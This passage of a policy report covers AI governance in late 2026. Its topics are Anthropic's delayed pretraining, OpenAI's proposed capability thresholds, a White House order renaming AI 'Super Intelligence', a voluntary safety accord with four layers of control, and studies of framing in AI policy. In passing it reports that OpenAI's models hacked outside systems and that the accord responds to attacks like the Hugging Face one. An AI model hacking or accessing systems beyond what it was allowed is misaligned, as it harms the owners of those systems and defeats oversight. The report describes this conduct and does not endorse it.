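Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

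Freedom Bunker points out that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed part of this in late October, when it said the company was postponing pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. One critic accused Amodei of missing a deadline and presenting it as restraint. The prospectus makes that less likely, because a company can be sued for misleading investors about why a product is late. But it also suggests that security was the original reason for the delay, and that Amodei later presented it as an example of pacing. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 9 percent the day the essay came out.

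Losing six weeks matters if, as Amodei says, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

#### OpenAI's answer

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes evolving limits on how intelligent even perfectly aligned AI may become relative to people, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would require evidence that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

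Amodei wants capabilities to wait until safety has caught up. OpenAI's proposal goes further by also calling for a ceiling on capabilities, although the ceiling could rise over time. But the proposal is much weaker on enforcement. Amodei would let a regulator block a model, while UA.News notes that OpenAI does not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

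To measure how intelligent a model is, OpenAI favours perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Jakub Pachocki had recently published. He concedes that labs calculate it differently, which makes it hard to compare companies. The bigger problem is that perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on it alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years, so the limit would have to rely heavily on the "other evaluations" that OpenAI wants to use alongside it.

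## The White House order renaming AI and the voluntary safety accord

On September 29, 2026, seventeen days after Amodei called for pacing, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. He and six of them signed a one-page accord on the safety of frontier AI, which took up part of what Amodei had asked for. Hours after the lunch, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing.

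### What agencies must now write

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Hindustan Times printed in full, requires executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to reword statutes or anything they issued earlier, such as regulations, contracts and grants, so the June order on testing frontier models keeps its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Another clause commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, and it is unclear how a civil servant should then respond to a member of the public who writes in to ask about AI.

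The order's official reason for the new name is that today's systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they named the field seventy years ago. Trump gave his own reasons to the UN General Assembly on September 22, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that the new name was "much more accurate" and "sounds much better", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

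Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, offered some support for the renaming. He pointed out that John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", later wished he had chosen something else, according to The National's *Typos and anger* (2026). McCarthy preferred "computational intelligence", so his regret supports dropping "artificial" but not replacing it with "super".

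Public opinion is the more likely motive. In a Quinnipiac University poll released the day Trump signed the order, 73 percent of voters opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails. The order doesn't mention these views, but Trump was openly looking for a name people would like better, and his party faced midterm elections five weeks later.

The order's legal definition is much less ambitious than its opening. It defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. An email spam filter probably qualifies. The order therefore renamed all these systems without changing their legal status.

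The order also called for a second definition. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a law defining "Super Intelligence" to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening, and to assess whether the new definition should replace the existing one for AI. No proposal had become public by early December, after the November 28 deadline, but Kratsios may have met it, since he only had to submit his text to the president.

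The public announcement on November 28 was a social media post. Annoyed that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial intelligence", Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence". He did not say who would have to use it. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the commission could issue guidance to listed companies or question them about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a study of the costs, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

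### A word that already had a meaning

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which does not yet exist. Most warnings about extinction and many proposals for treaties concern that kind of system. Six days before Trump signed the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the new name for AI conflicts with this established meaning.

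The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, had already proposed an international agreement to prevent the "premature creation of artificial superintelligence". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how states would move large clusters of AI chips to monitored sites and let inspectors check what the chips were doing. A similar draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition clearly excludes spam filters and film recommendation systems, but most people will see only the title, and in the government's new vocabulary a treaty against superintelligence sounds like a treaty against those systems too.

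The same goes for the bill from Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI. They announced it on September 23, the day after Trump's UN speech, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as drawing a line at one type of AI. The renaming has no legal effect on the bill, because Congress can define its terms however it likes, but it could matter in a campaign advertisement or in a poll that asks whether superintelligence should be illegal.

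The ambiguity appeared that same day at the UN Security Council, where Kratsios said the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk. He meant global governance of AI in general, which the administration already opposed. A listener who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" would have thought he was rejecting international control of machines smarter than any human.

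The order also leaves agencies without a short official name for the hypothetical systems. An official writing a memo about them can use "SI that far exceeds human abilities", but this is clumsy and makes the danger harder to discuss as a separate subject. There is no evidence that anyone at the White House intended this. Trump argued that the new name was more accurate and sounded better, so the confusion may be accidental.

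The new name could work against its purpose. Federal websites now use a word from warnings about human extinction to label a portal that answers questions about government services. And if officials believe the order's opening, which describes a technology of extraordinary power, it is odd that they are asking its makers to police themselves.

### Who uses the new name

Federal officials mostly use the new term. The Tamil newspaper Maalai Malar reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and government departments had begun to use "SI" in official communications. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House website's menu still included "Lead the World in AI".

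The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order also applied the new term to past policy, while keeping the framing of a race. The long extracts published by the Azerbaijani outlet 1news.az describe the July 2025 plan as a set of measures for winning the "SI race", though the plan's title still contains "AI". Trump had made the same change to his slogan at the UN, where he said "whoever wins AI" and then corrected it to "whoever wins SI".

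The clearest examples of company chiefs trying to use the new name come from events where they were guests of the administration or close to it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, speaking in Washington a few hours before the signing, said "AI", apologised, and promised he was "going to get good at this". Elon Musk corrected himself similarly at a White House event. Elsewhere, company chiefs still seem to say "AI". In his November 30 essay, published two months after the order, Amodei still wrote about the "AI automation loop".

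The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its programme to match. News organisations generally did not adopt the new name. Reuters still wrote "AI task force" and "AI accord" in December, in a report that CNA published as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. According to Maalai Malar, Trump wrote on October 8 that the White House would regard people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" as enemies.

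He had also hoped other countries would adopt the term, but China kept "AI", even in its own text on the incident channel it had agreed with Washington.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on September 30 directing the state agencies under his authority to keep using the term "Artificial Intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* reproduces the text, and an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *California governor Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), confirms the order. State officials appear to have complied, as the governor's website was still promoting his "nation-leading AI framework" in November, in a post titled *What they are saying*.

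This defiance was mostly for show, because Trump's order never applied to state agencies. But Newsom's order does counter Trump's framing by arguing that a new name cannot distract people from a failure to deal with documented risks. Newsom signed it on the same day as laws on AI job losses and workplace surveillance, so he could contrast his own actions with Trump's renaming.

Entman noted that once a term is widely accepted, people who use a different one risk losing credibility. With "Super Intelligence", people can instead lose credibility by using the new term. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and a critic of Trump, said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who endorsed the phrase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. After two months, the people using the new name are mostly those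 who work for the president or want something from him. This uptake is real, but it comes from the president's authority, and a later president could reverse it with another order.

### Four layers of control

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

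Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control.

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
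2. **An internal team** makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the other layers.

The words about hacking clearly respond to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The fourth layer gives safety staff somewhere to take a warning that executives have ignored. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But OpenAI's board has had an independent safety committee since 2024, so such a committee doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning.

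The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

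The accord comes closest to Amodei's proposals in the third layer.

| Layer of the accord | Closest proposal from Amodei | What the accord leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Risk assessments before training, internal use and release | Public reports of serious incidents, and a level of risk at which work must stop |
| Internal team | No close equivalent, though Anthropic already had risk assessment teams | Authority to overrule executives |
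| External auditor or evaluator | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Access like an employee's, and freedom to publish |
| Board committee | No close equivalent | Any duty to report to the government or the public |

The differences in the third row are large. Under the accord, a company could hire an auditor who visits once, checks a list of controls that the company wrote, and reports only to the board.

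The regular meetings on standards cover a small part of Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democracies. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI or mention an agreement with China. It also lacks the conditional pause included in the commitments that Meta and xAI accepted in Seoul in 2024.

### How far Trump moved

In mid-September, Trump dismissed the case for slowing down as a conspiracy. At the UN a week later, he still mocked people who warn that AI could "kill us all", but said the government would watch the technology and could use its existing law enforcement powers when necessary. On September 29, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but named no members.

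On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its stated job was to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*), which did not obviously include safety.

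The task force spent much of a meeting on December 3 adding dates to the accord, which had none. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists what the six companies agreed to do.

- By December 31, 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

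The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are due to start a month before the companies must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check them against. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The companies under audit will therefore have a large part in deciding what the audits cover.

Even so, the White House promised in a December statement that companies would hire people to monitor "model safety". The wording was notable after Vance's speech in Paris and Lutnick's renaming of the government's testing institute. The administration has become more willing to discuss safety, at least in private companies' terms.

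It has moved much less on regulation and speed. At the launch of the accord, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Reporting on the December meeting, iDNES.cz still described Trump as someone who does not share fears about AI and thinks nobody should slow it down. Trump's November agreement with Xi on military AI placed no limit on the labs.

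His government had acted far more forcefully in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Compared with that, an accord without penalties was a step back towards the light touch that Vance had promised in Paris. The administration spoke more warmly about safety over the autumn, but it had taken its strongest action of the year three months before the companies signed.

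### Whether the accord absorbed the demand for pacing

People who signed or promoted the accord immediately disagreed about what it was. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this as a declaration that the job was done.

Sacks's reading fits the theory that the White House absorbed Amodei's demand. In mid-September the heads of several leading labs were publicly calling for slower progress. By the end of the month some of them had signed a text that does not ask them to slow down, next to a president who had rejected the idea. When asked what it was doing about runaway AI, Washington could now say that the companies had promised to deal with it. Zuckerberg, who had said that labs should police themselves, gave up very little by signing.

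There are two problems with this theory. First, the accord did not quiet the people it was supposed to co-opt. In November, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory evaluators, a speed limit and a regulator able to block models. Second, the accord reached companies that his essay had not. Before September 29, only Anthropic and OpenAI among the six had responded to his call by promising outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Musk had expressed agreement in three words but had not made that promise. Under the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company accepted some kind of outside check, and nine weeks later they had a date for hiring someone to carry it out.

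The accord probably helped the push for outside auditing a little and did nothing for the push to slow AI development. How much it helped depends on the companies' contracts with their auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which came two weeks after the accord, shows how much a lab can offer if it wants to. But a company could equally comply with the accord by having an accounting firm give it a questionnaire.

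The accord's most useful statement for supporters of regulation may be its declaration that the four layers are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them. The six signatories gave up nothing by agreeing to it in September, but their lobbyists will now find it awkward to tell Congress that outside audits are unnecessary.

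## What experiments and text analyses show about framing in AI policy

President Trump renamed AI, betting that a different word would change how people feel about it. Researchers have tested similar ideas for several years. Some send differently worded messages to randomly assigned groups and compare the responses, while others classify large collections of policy documents. They have found that framing can change what people believe about AI, and that most governments use several frames at once. They haven't yet shown that any one strategy statement changed a policy.

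### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested whether American lawmakers pay more attention to stories about AI or to expert information (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank, and each presented AI as a matter of either international competition or ethics.

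One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar that December.

Compared with a plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Ethics and competition framings did equally well, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the same result in both parties. Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, as did those in states with no AI laws yet.

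This experiment is useful evidence about the race frame because it tested elected officials and their staff. Rivalry with China did not draw more clicks from them than a wrongful arrest in an American city. But clicks show curiosity rather than agreement, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when AI also looked like a bipartisan subject. Schiff and two co-authors later surveyed 129 state legislators for *How new issues become polarized* to examine whether that would last.

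Researchers can run experiments with legislators who are considering real bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes doing this while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of these briefings, chosen at random, so he could see how the information affected their positions. The bills were not about AI, but the same method would work for an AI bill.

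### Extinction and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a claim by critics of the 2023 extinction-risk statement that it would distract people from harms AI was already causing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

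Headlines about AI catastrophes raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect. After reading about catastrophe, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a likely range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so a true drop as large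 as 0.42 looks unlikely.

This answers only part of the critics' objection, which was mainly about politicians. Survey respondents can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the warnings and their own lives. After testing messages, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Some of them work for advocacy groups, which gives them a practical interest in what wins support, but also a reason to want a clear answer.

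Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can change a belief without leading anyone to join a campaign. It also does not mean that the extinction statement failed, since Rishi Sunak could cite it without a mass movement behind it.

The Schiffs' emails about competition are directly relevant to talk of a race. Researchers have had much less time to test "pacing", which became a common term only in July 2026.

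### Whether Congress follows the public

An experiment can show that a message has an effect, but not who usually influences whom. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied that question using the timing of tweets. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify which tweets discussed innovation, ethics or competition.

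The table gives the number of extra tweets Congress sent about a subject in a week when the public tweeted about it one standard deviation more than usual.

| Subject | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets | Increase | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | Very unlikely |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | Unlikely |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | Possibly |
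| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | Easily |

A surge in tweets from Congress went with an increase of only about 2 percent in the public's tweets, compared with 22 percent in the other direction. This suggests the public was leading, though the 22 percent increase is only one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

Schiff finds that the public leads Congress on the economic side of AI but not on ethics. This contrast could be due to chance, because the two estimates differ by a fifth of a tweet per week and there are so few tweets from Congress.

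Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter, with no sign that the public led the shift. During those years, China published its AI plan and Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The pattern fits the view that companies, experts and officials brought the idea of a race to Washington, but it doesn't show which of them did.

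People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and many of them presumably work in technology. A news story could prompt both them and members of Congress to tweet in the same week without either group influencing the other. Schiff himself warns against treating the weekly results as proof of causation.

### What American and European documents contain

In his earlier study of 63 federal documents, Schiff examined whether federal AI policy still followed the traditional approach to technology, which emphasises growth and national strength, or had turned towards social goals. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs from about 2,300 pages and found the innovation frame in 59 of the documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. More than half of the documents, 36, used all three frames, so they don't divide neatly into one group focused on the AI race and another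 focused on ethics.

The events that officials chose to mention were much more one-sided. About 96 percent of these mentions concerned subjects such as technical advances, military rivalry and the adoption of AI by industry. Only ten documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest. Wrongful arrests like that of Williams hardly appear, even though stories like his interested state legislators as much as China did. Officials also tended to justify ethical measures by their commercial value, for example by arguing that people would use AI more if they trusted it, and a count of documents that mention ethics would not show this.

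Schiff did all the labelling himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed with him. Most of the documents came from the executive branch. The collection leaves out congressional hearings, lobbying and private meetings, where much of the persuasion may take place.

Ulnicane and colleagues examined how their 49 documents proposed to settle public controversies over AI. They found that the documents expected governments both to promote AI and to protect people from its risks. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found a similar combination in the stated goals for AI. Policy documents promised both economic growth and help with social problems, but did not discuss whether the two goals were compatible.

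Ulnicane also shows that the fear of falling behind is decades old. Americans invested heavily in technology after worrying about a Soviet lead in space in the late 1950s and a Japanese lead in the 1980s. The same fear in an AI strategy may therefore reflect a habit of technology policy rather than the influence of any recent document.

Ulnicane and colleagues included only standalone texts on AI policy in general that were available in English. This made the documents easier to compare, but it excluded submissions to public consultations, where companies often say most plainly what they want.

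### Strategies that try to bring about what they describe

In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach published a study of the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that the study found all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used the uncertainty about its future to justify political leadership. This can then reinforce itself, because governments need a return on the money they have invested and have to keep the promises they have made. Bareis and Katzenbach call this a "lock-in" effect. They call the wider influence of such strategies "performative politics", which Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, explains as strategic stories helping to bring particular versions of AI into being.

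The idea is plausible, but a study of four strategies can't show what would have happened without them. Chinese technology companies, for instance, were investing heavily in AI before their government published its plan.

Drafters' accounts are better evidence of what strategies are for. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied 22 strategies from 21 European countries. They also interviewed three policy experts who had helped write or publicise such strategies, and one of the researchers sat on three national committees over six months.

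One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled that one country's president had "imposed the rhetoric". The advisers said they were writing for companies and the public as well as for officials, and one complained of media "hysteria" about AI. Nitze's group had also wanted NSC-68 to persuade people, though its readers were a small number of officials.

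Bucher and colleagues found that governments repeatedly paired fear with hope in their AI strategies. Belgium's strategy promises people more time for family and creativity, then warns that the country risks falling behind. Software that scores the emotional tone of sentences rated an unusually large share of them negative in the Austrian and Icelandic strategies. Iceland put its warnings near the beginning, while Germany kept most of its emotional language for later sections.

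Bucher and colleagues say that they did not measure readers' feelings or any effect on behaviour. Scoring software can wrongly count a dry list of "risks" as an emotional appeal, but they used it only to check and supplement their own reading.

### Comparisons across more countries

Research on a few rich countries may exaggerate how much of the world thinks of AI as a race. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* uses language models to identify frames in national strategies from 86 countries, published between 2017 and 2026, with people checking the results. It looks for Entman's four functions of framing and measures how much emphasis each frame receives. Preliminary results suggest that most strategies mix several frames and that the most common emphasis is building national capacity. Concerns about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology appear mostly in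 lower-income countries and middle powers. If these results hold up, many governments worry more about having to rely on the leading country's AI than about taking the lead themselves.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Africa. They read 35 speeches and public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. Every government presented AI mainly as a way to develop its economy and public services. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant near-term problems such as disinformation and data privacy, and paid little attention to the dangers of more capable AI.

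A government's priorities can also look quite different depending on which of its texts a researcher reads. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in the country's speeches and statements. They caution that their collection of texts is small and not fully representative, and that governments often promise more in their strategies than they can carry out.

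In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) report that governments often announce ethical aims without regulation to match. Their finding agrees with Schiff's but adds little support, because they describe their sample only as "15-20" strategies.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three camps in the AI debate, using one manifesto for each. They chose the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to represent people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want faster progress, and the research institute DAIR for critics of present harms. They argue that each camp treats the course of AI as fixed and so narrows the options that governments consider. That doesn't fit their description of DAIR as believing that people can reshape or refuse AI. Three manifestos also can't show which options any government considered.

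### Why counting words is not enough

Word counts give every document and reader equal weight, but a text's influence depends on who reads it and what they can do about it. In 1950 NSC-68 was secret and had few readers, so a count of public documents would have missed it. Officials may also repeat a slogan in a hundred reports without any effect.

Most of the documents in these studies are also old. Ulnicane and colleagues covered documents up to the end of 2018. The tweets in Schiff's study end in 2019 and the federal documents in 2020. The European strategies date from September 2017 to February 2020, although the study of them came out in 2026. These texts all predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how governments responded to the extinction statement, "Situational Awareness" or the call for pacing. The African and 86-country collections are more recent, but they cover national governments,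 not AI companies.

Experiments let researchers control the message, but they have to keep it short. Participants can read an email or five headlines in a few minutes, whereas "Situational Awareness" is 165 pages long. Short messages are still relevant, since many people know long documents only through summaries. But an experiment with headlines can't reproduce how NSC-68 presented one proposal among several alarming alternatives over many pages.

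### How to test a single document

A researcher could combine the two methods by randomly choosing which legislators hear about a document and then reading the bills they write for signs of its influence. Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 would be a good candidate because it makes an unusual proposal, a waiting period before a much stronger AI model may help build its successors. The word "pace" would be a poor sign of the essay's influence, since many people were using it before he did.

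The study would have five steps.

1. List the proposals and phrases in the essay that appear in no earlier public text.
2. Divide state legislators into two groups at random. Brief one group on the essay, and give the other a briefing of the same length on a different AI subject, such as electricity for data centres.
3. Collect the AI bills that members of each group sponsor in the sessions before and after publication. Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab keeps a database of these bills, which the Consumer Federation of America calls the best source available.
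4. Use software to find copied wording. For similar ideas in different words, use human readers who don't know a bill's date or its sponsor's group.
5. Compare how much the two groups changed.

The results below are hypothetical, with invented numbers for the share of each group's AI bills that contain one of the essay's proposals.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed on the essay | 4% | 16% | +12 points |
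| Comparison group | 5% | 11% | +6 points |

The estimated effect is 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. The 6-point rise in the comparison group could have come from the Hugging Face attack, lobbying or press coverage of the essay itself. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full 12-point rise to the essay.

The six points would therefore measure what a briefing adds to whatever legislators had already heard, not the essay's full effect. Legislators in the comparison group would certainly hear something. *Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that state lawmakers respond to national politicians as well as to their own constituents, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). Legislators also talk to colleagues in the same building. Assigning whole states to one group or the other would limit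 the influence of those conversations, but with only 50 states, chance differences between them could hide a modest effect.

The study would also need about 730 bills in each group to have even an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 16 and 11 percent, and more if legislators copied bills from each other.

Lobbying could also confuse the results. Anthropic had already been promoting a draft bill in Congress, so a state bill that resembled the essay might have come from a lobbyist's draft. Random assignment would keep lobbying from favouring one group, provided the lobbyists didn't know who had received the briefing. Researchers could also ask the bills' sponsors where they got their wording.

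The method suits legislatures because they have thousands of members and publish their bills. It would not work for Sunak's decision to hold a summit or the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models. A handful of people made those decisions, too few for researchers to divide into random groups.
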